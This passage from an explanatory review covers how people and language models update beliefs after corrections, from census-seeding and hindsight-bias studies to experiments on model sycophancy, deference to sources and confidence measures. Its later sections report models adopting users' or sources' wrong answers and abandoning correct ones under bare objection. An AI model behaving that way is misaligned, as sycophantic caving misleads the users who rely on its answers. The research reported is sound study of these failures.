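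A fourth experiment suggests a remedy. Friedman and Brown gave 271 students one true longitude from each continent, in nine different combinations, and the average error for North American cities fell in all nine. Among students who learned about Rio together with a North American city, the error fell from 28–31° to 18–20°. In the third experiment, it had stayed at about 31° among students who had the same Aleutian line but learned only about Rio. From the second fact, students learned directly where North America was, so they no longer had to infer it from South America.

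### Misremembering the first answer

People also have to remember their original estimate to work out how wrong it was. Learning the true value can interfere with that memory. People tend to remember their estimate as closer to the truth than it was, which is called hindsight bias.

Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023) connected hindsight bias with seeding in two experiments on country populations. In the first, people learned the true populations of the countries they had estimated, which is the usual procedure for producing hindsight bias. This also improved their estimates of other countries. In the second, nearly 300 people estimated the populations of 32 countries, received different kinds of numerical information by group, tried to recall their first estimates and then estimated a new set of countries. People who had learned only the populations of other countries still showed hindsight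 bias, and they also got better at estimating new ones.

Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024), in *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, found that the first estimates in the second experiment were typically too high or too low by a factor of about 2.3. People who were better at placing numbers on a blank line also made somewhat better population estimates, so part of the difficulty may be in handling large numbers.

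One explanation for the memory effect is that people reconstruct a forgotten estimate from what they now know. On this view, the distortion is a side effect of learning something useful. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) followed up the finding with a conceptual replication, a study that tests the same idea with a changed method or material.

Even if the updating is useful, the distorted memory can lead to mistakes when another correction arrives. Someone who first estimated 20 million but remembers estimating 25 million will think they were off by 5 million, instead of 10 million, when they learn that the true figure is 30 million. They will then underestimate how much their other estimates need to change. A language model avoids this problem as long as its original answer is still in the conversation.

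### Spreading through opinions

Corrections to yes-or-no beliefs and opinions are harder to study, since people don't give a number that researchers can compare with a census or a map. In *Anchored and Propagated Updating Within Pseudoscientific Belief Systems*, García‐Arch, Ballestero‐Arnau and colleagues (2026) studied such beliefs by asking 300 people in the US how much they agreed with 20 pseudoscientific claims, on a scale from 1 to 7. One claim was that a healer can cure illnesses by holding their hands close to the patient, as in Reiki. The participants then rated the claims again and, after each new rating, saw how much an earlier sample of 510 Americans had agreed with that claim on average.

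People received feedback on a claim only after rating it a second time, so the feedback could affect only their ratings of later claims. The gap between their ratings and the averages shrank as they went through the list, which suggests that they carried something over from one claim to the next.

García‐Arch and colleagues compared five models of how this happened. One assumed no learning at all, and the other four spread each gap to later claims in proportion to how strongly agreement with the two claims was correlated in the earlier sample. The best model, which accounted for about 84% of participants, also pulled every rating back towards the person's original one. With its average settings, it says

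new rating = 0.73 × original rating + 0.27 × expected opinion of others

The opinion a person expects others to hold starts from what that person assumed beforehand. Each earlier gap adds about 0.30 times the gap times the correlation between the two claims. Suppose others agreed with one claim 2 points more than the person had, and its correlation with the next claim is 0.5. The expected opinion on the next claim rises by 0.3 points, and the person's own rating rises by 0.27 times that, or 0.08 points. Gaps on several claims can add up to a larger change, but a single gap has very little effect.

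The task was to give their own opinion, and the feedback was about what other people believed, not what is true. Learning that many Americans believe in Reiki is at best weak evidence that it works, so someone who kept 73% of the weight on their original rating may have been quite reasonable. Such a small shift would look like under-updating if the task had been to guess the average opinion. Under the shared-bias model with a correlation of 0.5, someone who had missed the average by 2 points on one claim would then move their guess for the next by 1 point.

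People's responses also depended on whether the feedback supported their own beliefs. In an exploratory analysis, people who believed more strongly in the claims learned faster if they had underestimated how many others agreed, and more slowly if they had overestimated.

García‐Arch and colleagues suggest that public campaigns should correct claims that are strongly connected to many others, so that the effect spreads. Their model comparison only partly supports this, because none of the five models spread a gap equally to all the other claims. People may have moved all their ratings a little towards the feedback, whichever claims it was about. In that case, correcting a well-connected claim would change the other ratings no more than correcting any other claim would.

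## When do people spread doubt too little or too far?

A correction can also make people less sure of their other answers without changing those answers. Seeding experiments are little help in studying this because they mostly record people's estimates, not their confidence. Psychologists have instead studied confidence with simple visual tasks, where they can check that accuracy stays the same while confidence changes.

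### Confidence in one's own answers

In *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, Le Denmat, Verguts and Desender (2024) tested whether feedback on one task changes confidence on another. Their 34 participants judged whether a box held more red or blue dots, or more of one letter than of another. Each person trained on one of these tasks and saw a percentage after every answer, presented as the chance that the answer was right. The researchers generated these percentages with a formula, which they made generous in one session and harsh in the other, with about a week between them. Participants then did one of the two tasks without feedback and rated their confidence in each answer.

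Participants were less confident after the harsh feedback, even on the task they hadn't trained on. The effect size (η², roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation in confidence that the feedback explained) was 0.09 on the new task and 0.10 on the old one. Accuracy and speed didn't change noticeably. But the 95% range for the effect on the new task ran from 0 to 0.26, so this is fairly weak evidence that doubt spreads between tasks. The study had no benchmark for how confident people should have been after invented feedback, so we can't tell from it whether the doubt spread too far.

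People also use single answers to judge how good they are at a task overall. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, had 29 people alternate between two versions of a task in which they judged which of two boxes held more dots. Each version was either easy or hard, and came with either accurate feedback or none. After each block of 24 trials, participants chose the version they thought they had done better on, and their bonus depended on their results on it. They got 85% of the easy trials and 67% of the hard ones right, with or without feedback. Yet when choosing between an easy version without feedback and a hard one with it, they picked the hard one more often, by 28 percentage points.

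Participants underrated themselves on the version without feedback, compared with their real scores. In a second experiment with 29 other people, longer blocks made participants better at telling the easy version from the hard one when both came with feedback, but not when neither did.

Accurate feedback can still mislead if it is selective. In *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, Katyal, Huys and colleagues (2025) had 230 people, and then another 278, play games that tested perception or memory. The difficulty adjusted automatically so that everyone got about 71% right. A character called the auditor occasionally told players whether an answer was correct. In some blocks the auditor appeared mostly after correct answers, and in others mostly after errors.

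Players rated their overall performance much lower after the mostly negative blocks than after the mostly positive ones, by 1.77 standard deviations in both experiments, although their accuracy was the same. Their confidence in individual answers hardly changed. In the second experiment, the regression estimate was 0.28 for the overall rating and 0.015 for single answers. In the first, the effect on single answers was too small to distinguish from zero. A small effect also carried over from the perception game to early answers in a later memory game (0.016 in the first experiment and 0.012 in the second).

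Since accuracy was the same after both kinds of feedback, at least one set of overall ratings must have been inaccurate. But players presumably didn't know that the auditor was selective, and Katyal and colleagues didn't calculate what players should have concluded from the feedback they saw. Players with more symptoms of anxiety and depression responded to feedback much like everyone else, but feeling sure of individual answers raised their overall ratings less. This could explain why some people remain underconfident despite performing well.

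### Too little movement

Puzzles about bags of poker chips have a correct answer, so we can use them to test whether people revise their beliefs too little. In a well-known example from the 1960s by the psychologist Ward Edwards, one bag contains 700 red and 300 blue chips, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. People typically say there is a 70% to 80% chance that this is the mostly red bag, but the correct answer is 97%.

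The four blue chips cancel out four of the red ones. Each of the other four red chips multiplies the odds by 7/3, which brings them to about 30 to 1, or 97%. Someone who answers 75% has moved only as far as 1.3 red chips would justify. Edwards called this conservatism, and it is clearly under-updating, because the correct answer can be calculated exactly.

People can also accept a correction but keep using what they inferred from the false claim. Psychologists call this the continued-influence effect, and the standard experiment uses a news report about a warehouse fire. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) repeated it online with 78 people in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. The report came in 15 short messages, the sixth of which suggested that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in the building. The thirteenth message corrected this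 for some participants. Participants then answered six questions about the fire, such as what could have caused the fumes, and the researchers counted the answers in which they blamed paint or gas.

The correction clearly reduced the number of such answers (partial η² = 0.22 across the three groups). But Connor Desai and Reimers report that in earlier studies, people who had read a correction still blamed the paint and gas more than people who had never read about them, even when they remembered the correction. Giving people another cause, such as arson, usually helps, but the online experiment was too small to show whether this worked better than a plain correction.

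These readers fail to recompute. Their explanation of the fumes depends on the gas cylinders, so they should drop it when they learn there weren't any. People who never saw the false claim are a useful comparison group but not a full Bayesian benchmark, because a reader who saw it might reasonably suspect that the first message had some basis. A little lingering influence would then be justified.

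### Too much from weak evidence, too little from strong

Edwards's chips were strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, cite a survey of 21 papers on such puzzles that found under-updating to be by far the more common error. But they point out that whenever people in those papers saw a single draw, it pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time. They therefore tested 500 people on a wider range of evidence strengths. A computer picked a green or a purple deck at random and drew one card from it. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck contained. Given the card, the correct probability for the likelier deck ranged from 50.5% to about 95%.

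People were too confident when the correct answer was below 60%, roughly right between 60% and 67%, and not confident enough above that. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a formula to the answers. It measures the strength of the evidence, S, by the natural logarithm of the odds it gives, so a card that should make you 75% sure has odds of 3 to 1 and a strength of 1.1. On average, people responded as if the strength were

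0.88 × S^0.76

The formula gives these typical answers:

| Correct answer | Typical answer | Perceived strength of the evidence, relative to its real strength |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

People overreact to weak evidence by only a point or two, but that is large compared with the small change the evidence justified.

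Both errors can come from being insensitive to how informative the evidence is. Suppose you can tell which deck a card favours but have no idea how strongly. The best you can do is to treat every card as if it had typical strength, which is too much for a weak card and too little for a strong one. Most people have a rough idea of the strength, so they end up somewhere between the typical value and the true one. In the model, the exponent, 0.76 here, is

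variance of the real strengths / (variance of the real strengths + variance of the errors in judging them)

with strengths on a logarithmic scale. This is partial pooling again, with people pulling a noisy reading of the evidence towards the average. It can therefore be a sensible way to deal with one's own imprecision, although someone who could do the calculation exactly would do better. People who scored higher on a short test of careful reasoning were also closer to the correct answers for both weak and strong evidence.

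The pattern also appeared in settings other than cards. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans at different points in a game how likely a team was to win, and compared their answers with an independent statistical estimate. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to those in the fourth. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in betting and options markets, so the benchmark there was a general property of Bayesian beliefs. The expected squared movement of such beliefs must equal the expected drop in uncertainty. Prices moved too much when the outcome was still far off, and too little or about the right amount close to the end.

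Signal strength may also explain why studies of retracted evidence disagree. According to Augenblick and colleagues, one experiment found that people underreact to strong evidence and underreact even more to its retraction. Another study found that people overreact to retractions, but the retracted information may have been weak.

If the card formula also holds for related answers, people will doubt them slightly too much when the errors have little in common, and far too little when they have a lot in common. Suppose someone is 90% sure of an answer and learns that a related one was wrong. If the error correlation is 0.01, their confidence should fall to 89.1% under the m(1 − ρ) rule, and the card formula predicts it will fall to 88.6%. If the correlation is 0.5, it should fall to 45%, but the formula predicts 62%. These predictions are an extrapolation, and people may also misjudge the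 correlation.

The pattern doesn't always hold. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) argue that several features of evidence affect its strength. Someone who neglects one feature may become too sensitive to another and overreact to both weak and strong evidence.

### Counting the same source twice

People often overlook whether two pieces of evidence have a common origin. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate an unknown number from four reports. In one version, each report was an independent reading. In the other, the first report was a single reading, and each of the other three was the average of that reading and a new one.

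Suppose the first reading is 160 and the other three are 100. The best estimate is their average, 115. With overlapping reports, people see 160, 130, 130 and 130. If they average these numbers, they get 137.5, which is too high because every report includes the first reading.

Enke and Zimmermann scored answers on a scale where 0 is correct and 1 means completely ignoring the overlap. The median score was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with independent ones, with 47 people in each group. In the example, someone with a score of 0.68 would answer about 130. Higher pay hardly helped: the median was still 0.65. But in a simpler version of the task, the median with overlapping reports was 0.00, so many people can allow for a common source when the arithmetic is easy enough.

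In this experiment, neglecting the correlation makes people overreact relative to an exact benchmark. But the same neglect should make them doubt too little when a source turns out to be wrong. If three websites give the same figure and one retracts it, someone who thinks the sites are independent will keep trusting the other two, even if all three copied the figure from the same report.

### Judging an AI by one answer

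People who use an AI system usually see only a few of its answers and must guess how well it would do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such guesses for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 test categories, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

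For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and collected more data on those. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT then predicted an average chance of 0.46 that someone would change their estimate after a wrong answer, and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures may be too high for random pairs, because BERT's training data included extra pairs selected as likely to change people's estimates.

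When people expect a model to be mostly right, a wrong answer should count for more than a right one, so the larger effect of wrong answers isn't necessarily a bias. The figures also don't measure how large the changes were.

Errors on easy questions seemed to matter especially. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change people's view of whether the model could answer a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. Vafa and colleagues stress that this is their reading of BERT's predictions and doesn't hold universally. It would be reasonable to doubt a human chemist after such a mistake, because few people who understand chemistry get basic colours wrong, but an AI can fail an easy question and still answer a hard one.

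Vafa and colleagues also compared the predicted beliefs with how eight models performed. For a user who relies on a model when at least 50% sure that it will be right, GPT-4 got the best score, 0.569. For a user who wants to be 99% sure, it got the worst, 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca got the best, 0.392. They conclude that a few good answers from a large model can make people too confident in its other answers. But the scores for the cautious user are very close together, and all eight models are now old. The models' accuracy shows whether people's beliefs were right, but not how much they should have learned from a single answer.

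*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports lab experiments on how task difficulty affects people's judgments of an AI. People treated the AI's failures on tasks humans find easy, and its successes on tasks they find hard, as very informative about its overall performance. This distorted their beliefs and could lead to worse decisions about whether to use the AI, because a system that fails an easy task may still do well overall.

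A more recent experiment found a much weaker effect, if any. For *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 when the failures were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could be chance. However, participants also answered a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, and those answers did depend significantly on which diagrams had failed.

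Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind if an AI's abilities differ from a human's, as long as the pattern is easy to learn. For example, failing on the simplest diagrams is a strange pattern but an easy one to spot.

The study doesn't include an estimate of how much people should have bid, but we can make a rough one. If participants had taken the failure rate at face value and tried to maximise their expected winnings, their bids would have fallen from $0.45 after one failure to $0.25 after five, a drop of $0.20. The actual drop was $0.06. Ten examples aren't enough to justify taking the rate at face value, but even someone who gave their prior beliefs as much weight as the ten examples should have lowered their bid by $0.10. Bids also depended on how well people thought they could write instructions for the tool, so this is only a hint that they reacted too little to the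 number of errors.

### One faulty aid next to a good one

Keller and Rice (2010) studied whether an unreliable automated aid lowers trust in a reliable one nearby. In a simulated flight, participants did a tracking task while monitoring several gauges, each with its own automated aid. Participants treated a perfectly reliable aid much like the unreliable one beside it. Keller and Rice call this system-wide trust, as opposed to component-specific trust, in which people judge each aid by its own record.

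The doubt spread too far, judged by how reliable each aid actually was. Spreading it may have been reasonable at first, because two aids in the same cockpit could easily depend on the same faulty sensor. But each time an aid proves right, it gives better evidence about that aid than about the other. In a hierarchical model, trust in the two aids would therefore diverge as their records grew.

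## Do language models give a correction the right weight?

When a user says that an assistant's answer is wrong, how much the assistant should doubt its other answers depends first on how much it should believe the correction. The user may be mistaken, whereas a cockpit aid that misses a fault has certainly made an error.

### Discounting a doubtful correction

Suppose each of the assistant's ten river answers is right with probability m, and the user says that the one for Northport is wrong. Let q be the probability, after this objection, that the Northport answer really is wrong. If it is, confidence in the Eastfield answer should be m(1 − ρ). If it's right after all, it counts as a success, and confidence in Eastfield should be m + ρ(1 − m). The average of the two, weighted by q and 1 − q, is

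m − ρ(q − (1 − m))

With m at 0.9, ρ at 0.2 and q at 0.5, the result is 0.82. If the correction were certain, it would be 0.72. The part in brackets is the increase in the chance that the Northport answer is wrong, so the Eastfield answer should lose ρ times as much confidence as the Northport answer.

The value of q depends on how reliable the user is. The table keeps m at 0.9 and ρ at 0.2, and assumes that the user is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers.

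| How often the user judges answers correctly | Chance that Northport is wrong (q) | Confidence in Eastfield |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.74 |

An objection from someone who is only guessing should not change the assistant's confidence in its answer, while one from someone who is usually wrong should raise it slightly.

A corrected number can be unreliable too, perhaps because the user read it off a chart. If the user's figure has an error of its own, with variance ω², the share of the correction that should reach the other cities falls from ρ to

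τ² / (τ² + σ² + ω²)

With τ, σ and ω all at 10%, that share is a third, so the 20% correction to Northport raises Eastfield by 6.7%, to about 587,000, instead of to 605,000. Northport should rise by only two-thirds of the correction, to about 567,000. Eastfield still moves half as far as Northport, because ρ is 0.5. An assistant can therefore judge ρ perfectly and still spread a correction badly. If it moves Northport twice as far as it should, it will also move Eastfield twice as far as it should.

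Both formulas assume that the correction affects confidence in the second answer only by changing confidence in the first. That assumption fails if the user adds "you seem to be using the old census", which is a reason to doubt the Eastfield figure even if the Northport figure is right.

Current models seem to discount noisy numbers too little, at least in financial advice. People give different answers when asked twice how much risk they can tolerate, so an adviser should treat one answer as a noisy measurement and adjust it towards what the person's circumstances suggest. The formula in *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) implies that advice on how much to invest in stocks should keep 33% of its response to the answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and four other models kept 96% to 100%, Claude Haiku 5.5 kept 89% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 77%. The comparison assumes each model is right about how much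 a person's attitude to risk should matter.

### Clinging to an answer and dropping it too easily

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with an ideal Bayesian observer. In their main tests, they asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, 2,000 questions about which of two latitudes was right for a city. After the model answered, they gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. In half the conditions, they hid the model's first answer from it, which can't be done with people because they remember what they said.

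When advice of accuracy a opposes the first answer, the ideal observer multiplies the odds on that answer by (1 − a)/a. It therefore switches only if it was less sure of its answer than the adviser is accurate. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched much more readily:

| Stated accuracy of the advice | The ideal observer switches if less sure than | Gemma usually switched if less sure than |
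|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On a question with two options, advice that is right 50% of the time gives no information about the answer, but Gemma usually followed such advice unless its confidence in its own answer was at least 77%.

Showing Gemma its own answer, by contrast, made it less likely to change that answer. After opposing advice, it abandoned 85% of its answers when they were hidden and 39% when they were visible. Even when the advice was blank and gave Gemma no new information, a visible answer left its confidence 21 percentage points above the ideal.

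A chat assistant can normally see its earlier answers, so both biases operate at once. They nearly cancelled in Gemma, whose confidence in its answer ended up 9 points too high on average when the answer was visible and the advice opposed it. GPT-4o's confidence ended up 25 points too low under the same conditions, because seeing its answer only reduced how often it switched answers from 88% to 84%.

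When the models couldn't see their own answers, opposing advice moved confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have in Gemma 3 12B, 3.40 times in Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 times in GPT-4o. Agreeing advice had 1.08 to 1.26 times the ideal effect, so the models didn't overweight all advice equally. The researchers couldn't measure confidence in o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but it switched answers less often when it could see its own. All these models are now old.

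These experiments measured confidence only in the corrected answer, but the discount formula gives a rough idea of how the excess could affect a related one. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of two answers, ρ is 0.2, and an 80% accurate adviser opposes the first. Confidence in the first should fall to 69%. A drop 2.58 times as large would take it to 36%, and a model that used the full drop in the formula would end up 79% sure of the second answer instead of 86%.

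Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some simple reasons why models stick to visible answers. When they replaced the right answer to a very easy question with a wrong one, Gemma usually changed it, so it wasn't just copying. When they said that the visible answer came from another model, the bias vanished. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports the second result. In its tests, models gave their confidence in each of four options. Only one option could be right, so the four figures should have totaled 100%. They totaled between 135% and 243% when the user had proposed the answers, and between 198% and 315% when the model supposedly had.

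### Is sycophancy a way of weighing evidence?

Giving too much weight to opposing views looks a lot like sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth. The usual explanation is that people rate agreement highly during training, so models learn to seek approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose a broader explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* In their account, models revise their answers in response to all sorts of claims in the conversation, and sycophancy occurs when they give too much weight to a user's unsupported claim.

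Researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They took questions the models normally got right and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. Models adopted that answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as a professor or a textbook, than when it was the user's own belief. They also adopted it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their minds usually sided with the source.

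A desire to please the user can't easily explain this, or the result of another test in which the researchers told the models that only an independent grader, never the user, would see the answer. The user's false belief influenced the models about as much as before. But the user did have some extra influence, since models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or stranger the user mentioned.

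This makes sycophancy harder to fix. In another comparison, the models had initially answered half the questions wrong, and the suggested answers to those questions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected most suggestions from experts and textbooks, including correct ones. Instructions that warned models against deferring to users also made them less responsive to credible sources.

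Shapira and colleagues also looked for a common mechanism, though only in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They set to zero 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers. The models then gave in to users less often, but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their other abilities hardly changed. When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same.

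The study doesn't establish how often each model should have changed its answer. Shapira and colleagues point out that this would require knowing the model's initial confidence and exactly how informative the source was.

### Telling good sources from bad ones

Stating a source's accuracy makes it easier to say what a model should do. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told four models that a source with a given accuracy had chosen an option. The option was always wrong. The table shows how often each model switched to it on questions the model had answered correctly without the claim.

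| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Qwen seems to have ignored the stated accuracy. GPT-5.4 may have kept its own answers too often, though it looks the most robust. Most of these questions have ten options, so if a source is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its choice multiplies the odds of that option against any other by 81. Someone who gave their own answer a 90% chance of being right and the source's answer 2% should still switch. GPT-5.4 got only 46% of the questions right without help, so it should probably have switched on many of them if it accepted the 90% figure. It had no proof of that figure, though, and it might be reasonable for a model to discount it.

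The word "expert" also had a strong effect. The models switched to a wrong option 41.1% of the time when told that a subject expert had chosen it, compared with 12.5% when told that most people had. Being told that an expert had chosen the right option raised their accuracy from about 49% to 85%.

Very small models do worse with bad sources. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026), models with 2 to 3 billion parameters moved towards an answer after reading that a professor, a friend or the user's dog favoured it. The dog had about as much influence as the friend. On four-option questions, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B moved towards the suggested answer even when the source had 25% accuracy, which provides no information, or 0% accuracy, which rules the answer out.

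Under Bayes' rule, raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have made the odds of the suggested answer about 360 times as high. They became 4.3 times as high in Qwen and 1.5 times as high in Gemma. Both models moved slightly towards a suggested answer even when it came from "a malicious actor". They could move away from an answer if the professor said it was wrong, so they were able to treat a hint as negative evidence. Guo and colleagues needed up to 500 samples per question and condition, which made larger models too expensive to test.

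Outside experiments, sources rarely come with an accuracy rate, so a model has to judge them by reputation. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues studied this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), using numerical questions such as what share of Americans held some opinion in a given year. They asked 13 models for an estimate, gave them a figure attributed to one of 132 real news sites, and asked again. The figure was the true value multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, and the multiplier didn't depend on the site's reputation.

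Over almost 670,000 trials, the models hardly distinguished between reliable and unreliable sites. In matched comparisons, they changed their estimates more for the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. GPT-5, the best at keeping a correct estimate, did so 92% of the time. Across all models, when a model changed a wrong first estimate, the new one was about as likely to be further from the truth as closer to it. This is partly because most of the reported figures in the study were badly wrong.

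The models had information about the sites' reliability that they didn't fully use when revising their answers. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate a site's reliability before revising, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with established ones. The size of the revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings but only 0.09 with the established ones. Telling models to combine old and new evidence as a Bayesian would made them a little more sensitive to reliability, but also made them revise too much and abandon more correct answers.

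### Room to reconsider

Many of these experiments allowed only a short answer, which may matter a lot. Shapira and colleagues asked for just an option letter, as did Ravikiran and Vohra, who also switched off extended reasoning where they could. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had models answer a multiple-choice question, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before answering again.

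Revising its answers lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points when replies were limited to 96 tokens, but raised it by 5.7 points when the limit was 1,024. With the longer limit, the model corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers instead of 12.3%, so the short limit had mostly hidden its ability to find its own mistakes. It also abandoned 13.6% of its right answers instead of 8.4%, but the corrections outweighed these losses.

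Lee derives a rule for when such an objection helps. Let c be the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, known as caving. Accuracy rises if it was initially below

c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this threshold was 76%, and the model's initial accuracy was 66%. OLMo-2 7B took an easier test, where its threshold was 74% and its initial accuracy was 77%. It lost 1.2 points, though that could be chance. So the same habits can help on hard questions and do harm on easy ones.

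Lee tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a laptop. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had been at least 90% sure of. When it had to answer at once, adjusting its internal activity could stop it from abandoning right answers, but this also stopped nearly all the corrections. Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off.

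The effect of an objection also depends on what the user adds to it. In Tran (2026), *Not One Belief*, Qwen2.5-7B gave brief answers to 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", the model abandoned 71 of its right answers and corrected only 12 of its 81 wrong ones. By Lee's rule, such an objection would help only a model that was right less than 20% of the time. When the user stated an answer, the model was about as easy to mislead as to correct. It corrected 57 of its 81 errors (70%) when given the right answer and abandoned 77 of its 119 right answers (65%) when given a plausible wrong one.

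### Confidence measures that disagree

Different measures of a model's confidence can move in different directions after the same message. Tran used four measures on the same conversations. The first was the model's stated confidence, and the second was the likelihood of its answer, calculated from the token probabilities. The third, P(True), was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. The fourth was a probe, a simple classifier that Tran trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether its first answer was right, then applied unchanged to the second answer. The table shows the average change in each measure from the first answer to the second for Qwen2.5-7B, whose first answers were right 59.5% of the time.

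| User's second message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

After a true correction, the model became much more accurate, but its stated confidence fell by 0.15. Its stated confidence also fell by 0.10 when the user agreed with it, so that much of the fall may just come from continuing the conversation. If so, only the remaining 0.05 could be a response to the correction, and attributing the whole fall to the correction would overstate its effect threefold.

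The measures also differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Before the user objected and proposed a wrong answer, likelihood ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 85% of pairs, and stated confidence did so in 56%. After the objection, the figure fell to 63% for likelihood, rose to 73% for stated confidence, and stayed at about 86% for P(True). The probe's score rose even on answers that stayed wrong, so it seemed to follow whichever answer the model kept.

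Only Qwen2.5-7B showed this exact pattern. Four other models with 7 to 14 billion parameters also gave conflicting readings, but not the same ones.

Part of the reason may be that a model's stated confidence reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, whereas its token probabilities track whether the answer is correct, as Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. That readiness can change without new evidence. In *Nudgeability* (2026), reasoning models could answer a question themselves or delegate it. Replacing a sentence expressing confidence with one expressing doubt changed how often they answered themselves, by more than 60 percentage points in the largest cases. But whether a model changed its behaviour on a question was only weakly related to whether it would have got that question wrong.

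## Does a correction reach the facts and probabilities connected to it?

Some answers depend directly on the corrected one. For example, the number of hospital beds per person in Northport depends on the city's population. To test whether a model updates such answers, researchers usually change one fact and check others that follow from it, either with certainty or with some probability. These tests measure whether the model recomputes dependent answers, but they provide little evidence about whether it looks for a source of error that the corrected answer shares with others.

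### Changing someone's brother

The best-known test is RippleEdits, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2024. It contains about 5,000 changes to facts, with questions about connected facts for each one. Suppose a change gives the (invented) baker Anna Holt a brother the model didn't know about, a violinist called Ben. The questions could then be:

| Question | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
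| Who is Ben's sister? | Anna | Logical generalisation |
| What does Anna's brother do? | He plays the violin | Combining the new fact with one about Ben |
| Who is the brother of the founder of Holt's Bakery? | Ben | Combining the new fact with one about Anna |
| Who is Annie Holt's brother? | Ben | Recognising another name for Anna |
| Who is Anna's sister? | Still Clara | Keeping her other siblings |
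| Where was Anna born? | Same as before | Keeping other facts about her |

The new fact should affect the first four answers and leave the last two alone.

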